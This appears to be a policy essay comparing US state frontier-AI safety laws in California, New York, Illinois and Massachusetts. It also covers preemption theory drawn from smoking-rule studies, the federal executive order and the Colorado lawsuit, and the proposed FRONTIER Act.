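New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on condition that legislators amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In her memorandum, she complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

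The amending act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaces the main part of the original law. Its definition of catastrophic risk matches California's almost word for word, and the safety framework it requires must cover the same ten subjects in the same order. To explain the need for the law, the act cites a finding that big developers already publish such frameworks voluntarily, and this finding also follows California's wording closely.

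Borrowing California's text also weakened some of New York's provisions. A first violation could originally have cost a developer up to $10 million and a repeat violation up to $30 million, but the amendments cut these maximums to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The final law also omits the outside audits, the whistleblower protection, and the ban on releasing models that posed too high a risk, all of which had appeared in earlier versions.

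There are two explanations for the removal of the audit requirement. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, feared that a weak audit clause would limit what other states required. CSIS attributes the removal to fierce opposition. Both could be right, since opposition may have weakened the clause.

New York also improved on California's text. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, so New York officials could learn of an incident 12 days before California officials do. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules. Large developers must file a statement naming their main owners, and the office will publish a list of those that have filed. The list should show which developers are covered, since outsiders often cannot tell which models fall under the law. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that only three models had passed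 10^26 calculations by May 2026. The true number is probably higher, because developers seldom publish their models' calculation totals.

New York could not have learned from SB 53's results, because the California law had been in force for less than three months. Hochul wanted more precise wording, and California's law had more precise wording that companies were already preparing to follow. This fits Magnuson's argument that a law becomes more attractive once others use it.

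New York and Illinois also adopted a gap in California's definition of "critical safety incident", which counts theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a model that can design weapons, the developer would not have to report the theft under this clause until somebody had been hurt. California's separate chapter on whistleblowers uses a broader definition that includes property damage.

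### Massachusetts and the speed of copying

On 8 October 2025, nine days after Newsom signed SB 53, a committee of the Massachusetts Legislature filed *Senate No. 2630* (2025), which reproduced the California text. The bill included a public computing programme called MassCompute, modelled on California's "CalCompute", as Agency Checklists reported. A related bill in the Illinois General Assembly, *SB3312*, proposed an "ILCompute". A public computing cluster has little to do with preventing catastrophes, so its appearance in all three states suggests that the Massachusetts and Illinois drafters began with the whole California act and decided later what to cut.

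In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate put a chapter on frontier AI into an economic development bill. Senator Rush proposed going much further in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026). Large developers would publish a risk report at least every 180 days and undergo a yearly audit. Independent evaluators would test the developers' models at least every 120 days and state whether they disagreed with the developers' own assessments. The audits would start in 2027, a year earlier than in Illinois.

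A 41-word sentence on auditors' qualifications in Rush's amendment is identical to one in the Illinois bill that Governor JB Pritzker had signed 17 days earlier. The amendment may have taken the sentence from that bill, or both may have used an older draft from elsewhere.

The Massachusetts Senate passed an economic development bill with AI rules attached just after midnight on 24 July, and the bill moved on to negotiations with the House (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill*, 2026). New rules let legislators hold formal votes on such negotiated bills after the old deadline of 31 July (Healy, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*, 2026).

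### Illinois adds an auditor

Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as using the "same core regulatory template" as California and New York. The law combines California's whistleblower protection with New York's 72-hour deadline and higher fines for repeat violations. From 2028, it also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), which neither California nor New York does.

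The text that the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, explains how the audit works:

1. The developer chooses and pays an auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result.
2. The auditor sees all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can forbid copying or note-taking.
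3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls.
4. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

The auditor checks compliance, not whether the model is safe. In the earlier example, an Illinois auditor would find that developer A had broken its promise and could give developer B a clean report. The audit is still useful because A's breach might otherwise go unnoticed outside the company. But a company can pass by setting itself an easy test. Rush's amendment would address this by having evaluators assess the models themselves.

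Illinois legislators also had before them a bill that used the same idea to limit developers' liability. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), as introduced in February, a developer that published a safety protocol and transparency report would not be liable for critical harms unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. A legislature that took the disclosure duties from one bill and the liability shield from the other could leave victims worse off than if it had passed no law.

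### Where the text has reached

| State | Status | Who is covered | Core duties | Differences from California's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Signed 29 September 2025, in force since 1 January 2026 | Models above 10^26 calculations, with most duties for developers above $500 million in revenue | Framework, transparency and incident reports, whistleblower protection | None |
| New York | Signed December 2025, amended 27 March 2026, in force from 1 January 2027 | Same | Same, without whistleblower protection | 72-hour reports, public list of developers, rule-making office, fines up to $3 million |
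| Illinois | Signed 6 July 2026, in force from 1 January 2027, with framework and audit from 2028 | Same | Same | Yearly outside audit, 72-hour reports, public list of developers, fines up to $3 million |
| Connecticut | Enacted in 2026 | Employees of frontier developers | Whistleblower protection only | No framework, incident reports or audit |
| Massachusetts | Passed the Senate on 24 July 2026, then went to negotiations | Same in the 2025 bill | Same in the 2025 bill | Rush's amendment proposed audits and regular independent evaluations |
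| Michigan | Early stage in June 2026 | Developers spending over $5 million on a model and $100 million in a year | Framework, risk assessment and outside audit | Lower cost threshold, and developers decide how to report incidents |

*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) describes Connecticut's entry as one narrow provision of the New York and California model.

Only California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that require safety frameworks and incident reports, and Democrats lead all three. By contrast, Brennen counts 14 states that passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products in the first half of 2026, eight of them under full Republican control. Most of those laws also build on earlier ones in California and New York. States that adopted the frontier template copied its wording closely, but few have adopted it. It may not need to spread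 far, since few companies train frontier models and all of them want customers in large states. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) already describes the three laws as "essentially a national framework".

The frontier AI laws in California and Illinois both bar cities and other local governments from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The shared text therefore prevents stricter local rules on that subject in both states, though other states can treat it as a minimum and exceed it.

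### What the CSIS comparison found

CSIS compared nine documents: six state bills or laws, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the commitments AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a proposal from the AI company Anthropic. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess the risks of their models, and act to reduce those risks.

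The stricter measures mostly disappeared. No current state bill includes SB 1047's shutdown requirement, and no state has enacted a ban on releasing models that pose too much risk. CSIS suggests that the final version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", with Massachusetts and New York moving quickly towards it.

The wording of New York's amendment is good evidence that SB 53 changed what the state enacted, but weaker evidence that New York would otherwise have kept its stricter rules. CSIS argues that the frameworks developed together, because the same companies, academics and campaign groups took part in all of them. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then led part of the work on the European code. Companies that opposed New York's original duties would have opposed them even if California had passed nothing. Lock-in is also incomplete, since Illinois legislators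 added an audit duty that California and New York had both removed.

### A floor, or the industry's own rules?

Defenders of these laws can describe SB 53 as a minimum that other states can build on. A state that starts from it doesn't have to reopen the debate over definitions and can focus on one improvement. New York required faster reporting and Illinois added audits, while Rush's amendment would have added independent testing.

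Critics can argue that states have mostly written existing company practice into law. SB 53's findings describe safety frameworks as "an industry best practice" that the major developers had already adopted. Twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. Anthropic published its proposal while states were debating their bills and offered it as a model for legislators, much as Workday did with hiring software.

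The critics are largely right about the content of the framework duty, but a legal framework differs from a voluntary one when a company wants to break its promise. Under SB 53, a company can be fined for breaking its framework or misleading the public about it, and it cannot quietly withdraw the document. It can still weaken the framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore most affects companies that had published little and leading companies that later regret their promises.

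Whether copying has strengthened or weakened these rules depends on what they are compared with. Illinois repeated most of California's duties almost word for word and added yearly audits, faster incident reports, a public list of developers and higher fines for repeat violations. New York added all of these except the audits, but left out whistleblower protection. Its law is also weaker than the version its legislature first passed, with fines a tenth as large. Copying has helped most so far by giving Illinois a base for its audit requirement, but it did the most harm in New York, where it provided a respectable reason to require less of developers.

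### Has any company behaved differently?

Nobody has yet shown that these laws changed what a developer does. CSIS collects several ratings of company practice, and they are low. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. SaferAI's highest score for a company's risk management was 34%. Ratings from 2025 cannot show what a law that took effect in 2026 has changed, but researchers can use them as a baseline.

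A later improvement would still be hard to credit to the states, because the European rules cover more models and more kinds of harm, and companies that sell in both places also have to meet them. Researchers would need to find changes that only an American state law required, such as a new framework from a developer that does not sell in Europe.

In the clearest act of restraint so far, Anthropic voluntarily limited access to its Mythos model to selected organisations in April 2026 because the model could find security flaws in software. CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled that decision. Under SB 53, the state could at most have punished Anthropic for breaking a promise in its own framework.

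Official evidence will arrive slowly. California's Office of Emergency Services must report on critical safety incidents every year from 1 January 2027, New York's office from 2028 and the Illinois agency from 2029. All three reports will combine and anonymise incidents, so readers will not learn which companies were involved. A report with no incidents would also be hard to interpret, since the theft of model weights need not appear unless somebody was hurt.

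## What happens when a higher level of government steps in?

Once enough cities have adopted a rule, state legislators can extend it to the whole state, leave the matter to the cities, or bar cities from regulating it. Shipan and Volden (2006), in *Bottom-Up Federalism*, studied how local antismoking rules affected the chance of a state law. Congress now faces similar choices about state AI laws.

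### City smoking rules and state laws

Local rules can lead to a state law or reduce demand for one. Restaurant owners who fear losing customers to the next town may want the state to bind everybody, and ambitious state politicians may take up a policy that voters have already accepted. But the people who most wanted the rule may stop pressing the state once they have it where they live.

Shipan and Volden followed all 50 states from 1975 to 2000, using much the same method as in their later study of 675 cities. They recorded when each state first limited smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and the sale of cigarettes singly or outside their original packs. They then tested whether a state became more likely to act as more of its people lived in cities with a similar rule.

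Across all states, local rules had no detectable effect, because the snowball and the pressure valve cancelled each other out. The difference appeared when Shipan and Volden took account of how professional each legislature was. The pressure valve was stronger in just over half of the states, the two effects nearly balanced in about a third, and the snowball was stronger in the rest. These are their estimates for restaurant rules, with legislators' pay (in dollars of 2000) standing for professionalism:

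| Legislators' annual pay | Yearly chance of a state rule if no city has one | Yearly chance if half the population has a local rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | Near zero |
| $35,000 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| $70,000 | Under 2% | Over 16% |

The last column describes an extreme case, since on average only about 7% of a state's population lived under a local restaurant rule. At that average, the odds of a state law in a state with unpaid legislators were still about 30% lower than if no city had acted.

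Where health lobbies were strong, local rules could also make a state rule more likely instead of less. In states where health groups were not among the 20 most influential lobbies, covering another ten percentage points of the population with local limits on young people's access to tobacco cut the odds of a state limit on single cigarettes by 56%. Where health groups were in the top ten, the same increase raised the odds by about 16%. When Shipan and Volden tested each kind of rule separately, the lobbying result was clear only for rules on cigarette sales, and the result for pay was clear only for rules on buildings and restaurants.

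Bans on rent-setting software spread from cities to California and New York, which looks like a snowball effect. But two states are little evidence, and California's legislators were paid far more than most, about $100,000 in the period that Shipan and Volden studied. Campaigners in states with part-time legislatures should take the pressure valve effect seriously, because winning an AI ordinance in the largest cities could make a state law less likely. Shipan and Volden advised antismoking groups in such states to put more of their effort into the state capital.

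Congress can raise standards when it steps in. In 1992 it passed the Synar Amendment, under which states could lose part of their federal funding for preventing and treating addiction if they didn't keep cigarettes from people under 18. The odds that a state would limit sales of single cigarettes then tripled.

### How a preemption clause works

A legislature takes power from a lower government through a preemption clause, which states whom it binds, what they may not do, and on what subject. The clause often lists exceptions and may expire after some years.

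The effect depends on whether the higher rule is a floor, which lets lower governments adopt stricter rules, or a ceiling, which doesn't. Suppose a state lets police keep plate-reader records for at most 30 days, and one city wants a limit of seven. If the state rule is a floor, the city may set its seven-day limit but may not allow 90 days. If the state rule is a ceiling, the city's limit is void and its police may keep records for 30 days. Legislators can also forbid lower governments to make rules and write none of their own, as the moratorium on state AI laws that the US Senate rejected in 2025 would have done.

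Many states have limited city rules for self-driving vehicles, and Missouri legislators tried to do the same in 2026. Their bill would bar any city, county or state agency from trying to "prohibit, tax, or regulate" such vehicles, and its official summary, in the Missouri House of Representatives' *HCS HBs 2069 & 2208*, lists no exceptions. The state's Department of Public Safety would write the detailed rules. A company would have to give the department a plan for dealing with the police, prove that it could pay for damage, and report crashes. Its remote operators would have to be in the United States and hold a driving licence.

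In a fiscal note from the Missouri House of Representatives (2026), Branson's police department objected that cities should be able to charge reasonable fees for the extra work of investigating crashes and other problems. The legislature's analysts accepted that local governments might face some costs.

Stokes (2026) made the case for the ban in *Regulations Regarding Autonomous Vehicles*, testimony published by the Show-Me Institute, a free-market think tank. Stokes argued that Missouri's local governments had met Uber, Lyft and Airbnb with a confusing mix of rules and taxes, and accused the St. Louis taxicab commission of trying to keep Uber and Lyft out. This is a good argument against letting a city shut out a new service, but a weaker one against fees that cover costs the city actually bears. Legislators could have barred cities from excluding services while still allowing such fees.

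An earlier bill, the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 218*, had the state claim "the entire field" of rules on operating vehicles with automated driving systems. This approach, which lawyers call field preemption, prevents a city from arguing that its rule covers something the state has not addressed, such as robotaxis waiting on residential streets.

Missouri's House passed the 2026 bill despite objections about jobs from the state's AFL-CIO union federation, according to Land Line's *Autonomous trucks spark state-by-state fight over safety and jobs* (2026). A Senate committee voted for it on 20 April (BillTrack50, 2026), but the Teamsters helped to defeat it and other driverless-vehicle bills that year. The dispute about lorry drivers was therefore part of the reason Missouri's cities kept whatever powers they had.

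### The White House order and the Colorado lawsuit

In November 2025, four months after the Senate dropped the moratorium, President Trump said the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). On 11 December, he signed an executive order toward that goal.

A president cannot void a state law by order, so Trump directed federal departments to pressure the states. The Justice Department was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state AI laws by 11 March 2026 and explore withholding federal broadband money from states that had them. The Justice Department announced the task force on 9 January, according to *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) by the law firm Baker Botts. The firm expected slow results because the Commerce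 Department would first have to refer a law, the Justice Department would have to sue, and a court would have to block it.

Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination was the only state law the order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes the department's intervention as apparently the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law since the order.

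xAI made four arguments, which Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) sets out. It claimed that the law compelled speech, regulated companies outside Colorado, was too vague, and violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The Justice Department relied on equal protection, and Jenner & Block notes that its complaint did not mention effects on other states. That is odd, given that Trump had justified the order by the burden of 50 different regimes. The equal protection argument has nothing to do with a patchwork. If it is right, Congress could not impose Colorado's duty on the whole country either.

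Colorado replaced the law in May. The lawsuit cannot explain the replacement's design, since the state's working group had produced its draft by March. At most, the lawsuit gave legislators another reason to pass the bill quickly. xAI has also sued over a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

### 109 laws from 29 states

According to Brennen, states had enacted 109 AI laws in 2026 by 1 July, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states enacting any fell by a larger proportion, from 39 to 29, so the average among those states rose from 3.1 laws to 3.8.

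It is tempting to credit the executive order, but several other explanations fit the same figures:

- **The calendar:** Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, which could account for up to four of the ten missing states. Ten of the 21 states that had not acted, including California, were still in session on 1 July.
- **Earlier laws:** 46 states enacted an AI law at some point in 2025, so some may have had less left to do.
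- **Waiting for Congress:** Craig Volden, Charles Shipan and a co-author found that national debate over smoking made states with less professional legislatures and weaker health lobbies less likely to act. The USC Bedrosian Center's *Are States the Little Engines that Could?*, their own summary of the work, suggests that these states may have hoped Congress would deal with the issue for them. A legislature can wait for Congress without fearing a lawsuit.

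The pattern of states that acted doesn't settle the matter either. Brennen found that 61% of states under full Republican control had enacted an AI law, against 69% of those under full Democratic control, a small difference for a threat from a Republican president. States that had not acted stood to receive more broadband money on average, $921 million against $742 million, which is what deterrence would predict. But much of that gap is California, with about $1.9 billion at stake. Moving California to the other group would cut the gap from $179 million to $94 million. (Brennen's article prints the two resulting averages the wrong way round.)

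Federal pressure may have had more effect on which subjects states regulated. Trump's order listed child safety and data centres among the subjects it would leave to the states, and in 2026 states passed many laws on both, while broad rules on algorithmic discrimination nearly disappeared. Brennen thinks child safety and data centres would have attracted attention anyway. Better evidence of deterrence would be a sponsor who withdrew a bill and cited the order, or a committee that asked its lawyers about the broadband money before amending a bill.

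### What the federal bills would override

Congress has a stronger tool than the president because a valid federal statute can override state law directly. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill on frontier models.

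| | Great American AI Act, June draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July |
|---|---|---|
| State rules overridden | Laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models | Developers' disclosures, outside audits and incident reports concerning catastrophic risk |
| State rules preserved | Rules on the use of AI, general laws and common-law claims | General laws, rules on the use of AI, protection of minors, and states' own purchasing |
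| Expiry | After three years | No date in the preemption clause |

The June column follows Lori Trahan's office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), and the July column follows the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). Under the July bill, no state, city or county could adopt or enforce a rule that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three listed areas. A court could read "new" as sparing laws already in force, but Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as targets. Whistleblower protection is not one of the listed areas, so California, Illinois and Connecticut could probably keep their whistleblower protections.

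The bill would replace the state laws with similar federal duties, including a published safety framework, incident reports and a yearly outside audit. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and help enforce the law. The bill would count a developer as large if it had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years, while the states' test is $500 million in annual revenue. The federal duties could therefore apply to a well-funded laboratory with few customers that is exempt from most of the state duties.

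Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had objected to the June draft's broad preemption, backed the July bill after the sponsors narrowed it, according to a release from Lori Trahan's office. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would also override state AI laws. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that this draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

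Neither has become law. On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Jung argues that no override will pass without a compromise between the parties.

### One rule or fifty

The first argument for a single national rule is that complying with many state laws costs small companies a larger share of their revenue. Suppose a company spends $200,000 to study and comply with each state's AI law, and 20 states have one. The total of $4 million is 0.8% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million, but 80% for a start-up earning $5 million. California's law on training data raises this problem because it applies to developers of every size, including start-ups and those that release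 open-source models.

A patchwork of state laws costs much less when states copy one another. If 20 states pass nearly the same text, and each one after the first costs $20,000 in extra filings, the total falls to $580,000. That is still 12% of the start-up's revenue, so exempting small firms matters too. The three frontier laws already share similar text and exempt small firms. Copying can provide some of the uniformity that supporters of preemption want, without an act of Congress.

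Supporters also warn of conflicting duties. Most differences among the frontier laws do not force a company to disobey one state in order to obey another. A company that reports a safety incident within New York's 72 hours, for example, also meets California's 15-day deadline. Companies can often avoid a true conflict by treating residents of each state differently, but they cannot do so when training a model, which happens once for the whole country. The case for a national rule is therefore stronger for how companies train models than for how employers or landlords use them, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors drew roughly that line.

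Supporters of state authority argue that states act faster and can try out different rules. States enacted 159 AI laws in 2025, while Congress was still debating whether to stop them. Trahan's office says the June draft would "federalize" the leading state frontier laws, so its drafters had existing texts to borrow from. California's legislators dropped a requirement for yearly audits, but Illinois legislators later passed one, and yearly audits then appeared in the federal bill.

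It is fair to object that speed has its own drawbacks and that few of these experiments have produced results. Colorado passed its 2024 law in four weeks and replaced it before it took effect. But the lack of results is also a reason for Congress to wait, at least on frontier models. California's first official report on safety incidents is not due until January 2027, and a federal override before then would end the experiment just as it was starting to produce evidence.

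### A ceiling at the weakest common rule

Negotiators seeking a national rule that every state can accept may adopt only the requirements that existing laws share, in their weakest form. For frontier models, that would mean a published framework, transparency reports, and 15 days to report an incident. Illinois would lose its audits, New York and Illinois would lose their 72-hour reporting deadline, and California and Illinois would lose their whistleblower protection.

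Whether such a ceiling would reduce protection overall depends on how far state rules already reach. Suppose the country has ten states of equal size. Seven have no rule, and the other three have rules that give their residents protection worth 2, 3 and 5. This is the total protection across the ten states:

| | If each rule protects only that state's residents | If companies follow the strictest rule everywhere |
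|---|---|---|
| No federal law | 10 | 50 |
| Federal ceiling at 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Federal floor at 2 | 24 | 50 |

In the first column, even a weak ceiling doubles total protection, because seven states gain protection and only two lose some. Hiring software is close to this case, since companies can limit notices and audits to the places that require them. In the second column, the same ceiling removes more than half of the protection people already have. Frontier models are closer to this case, because people in every state can read published safety frameworks and audit summaries. A floor protects people at least as much as a ceiling in both columns, though companies would still face different state rules.

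The FRONTIER Act is stronger than the weakest common rule. Besides requiring audits, it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that none of the three states has. But it would still stop a state from trying something better, such as the independent testing every 120 days that a Massachusetts senator proposed in July.

A federal ceiling can lock in a gap in state law. New York and Illinois copied such a gap from California, whose definition of an incident lets a developer leave stolen model weights unreported until somebody is hurt. The FRONTIER Act's drafters closed the gap by counting any unauthorised access to the weights as an incident. If Congress had instead copied California's definition into a ceiling, no state could have corrected it, and the gap would have remained until Congress or a federal regulator acted.
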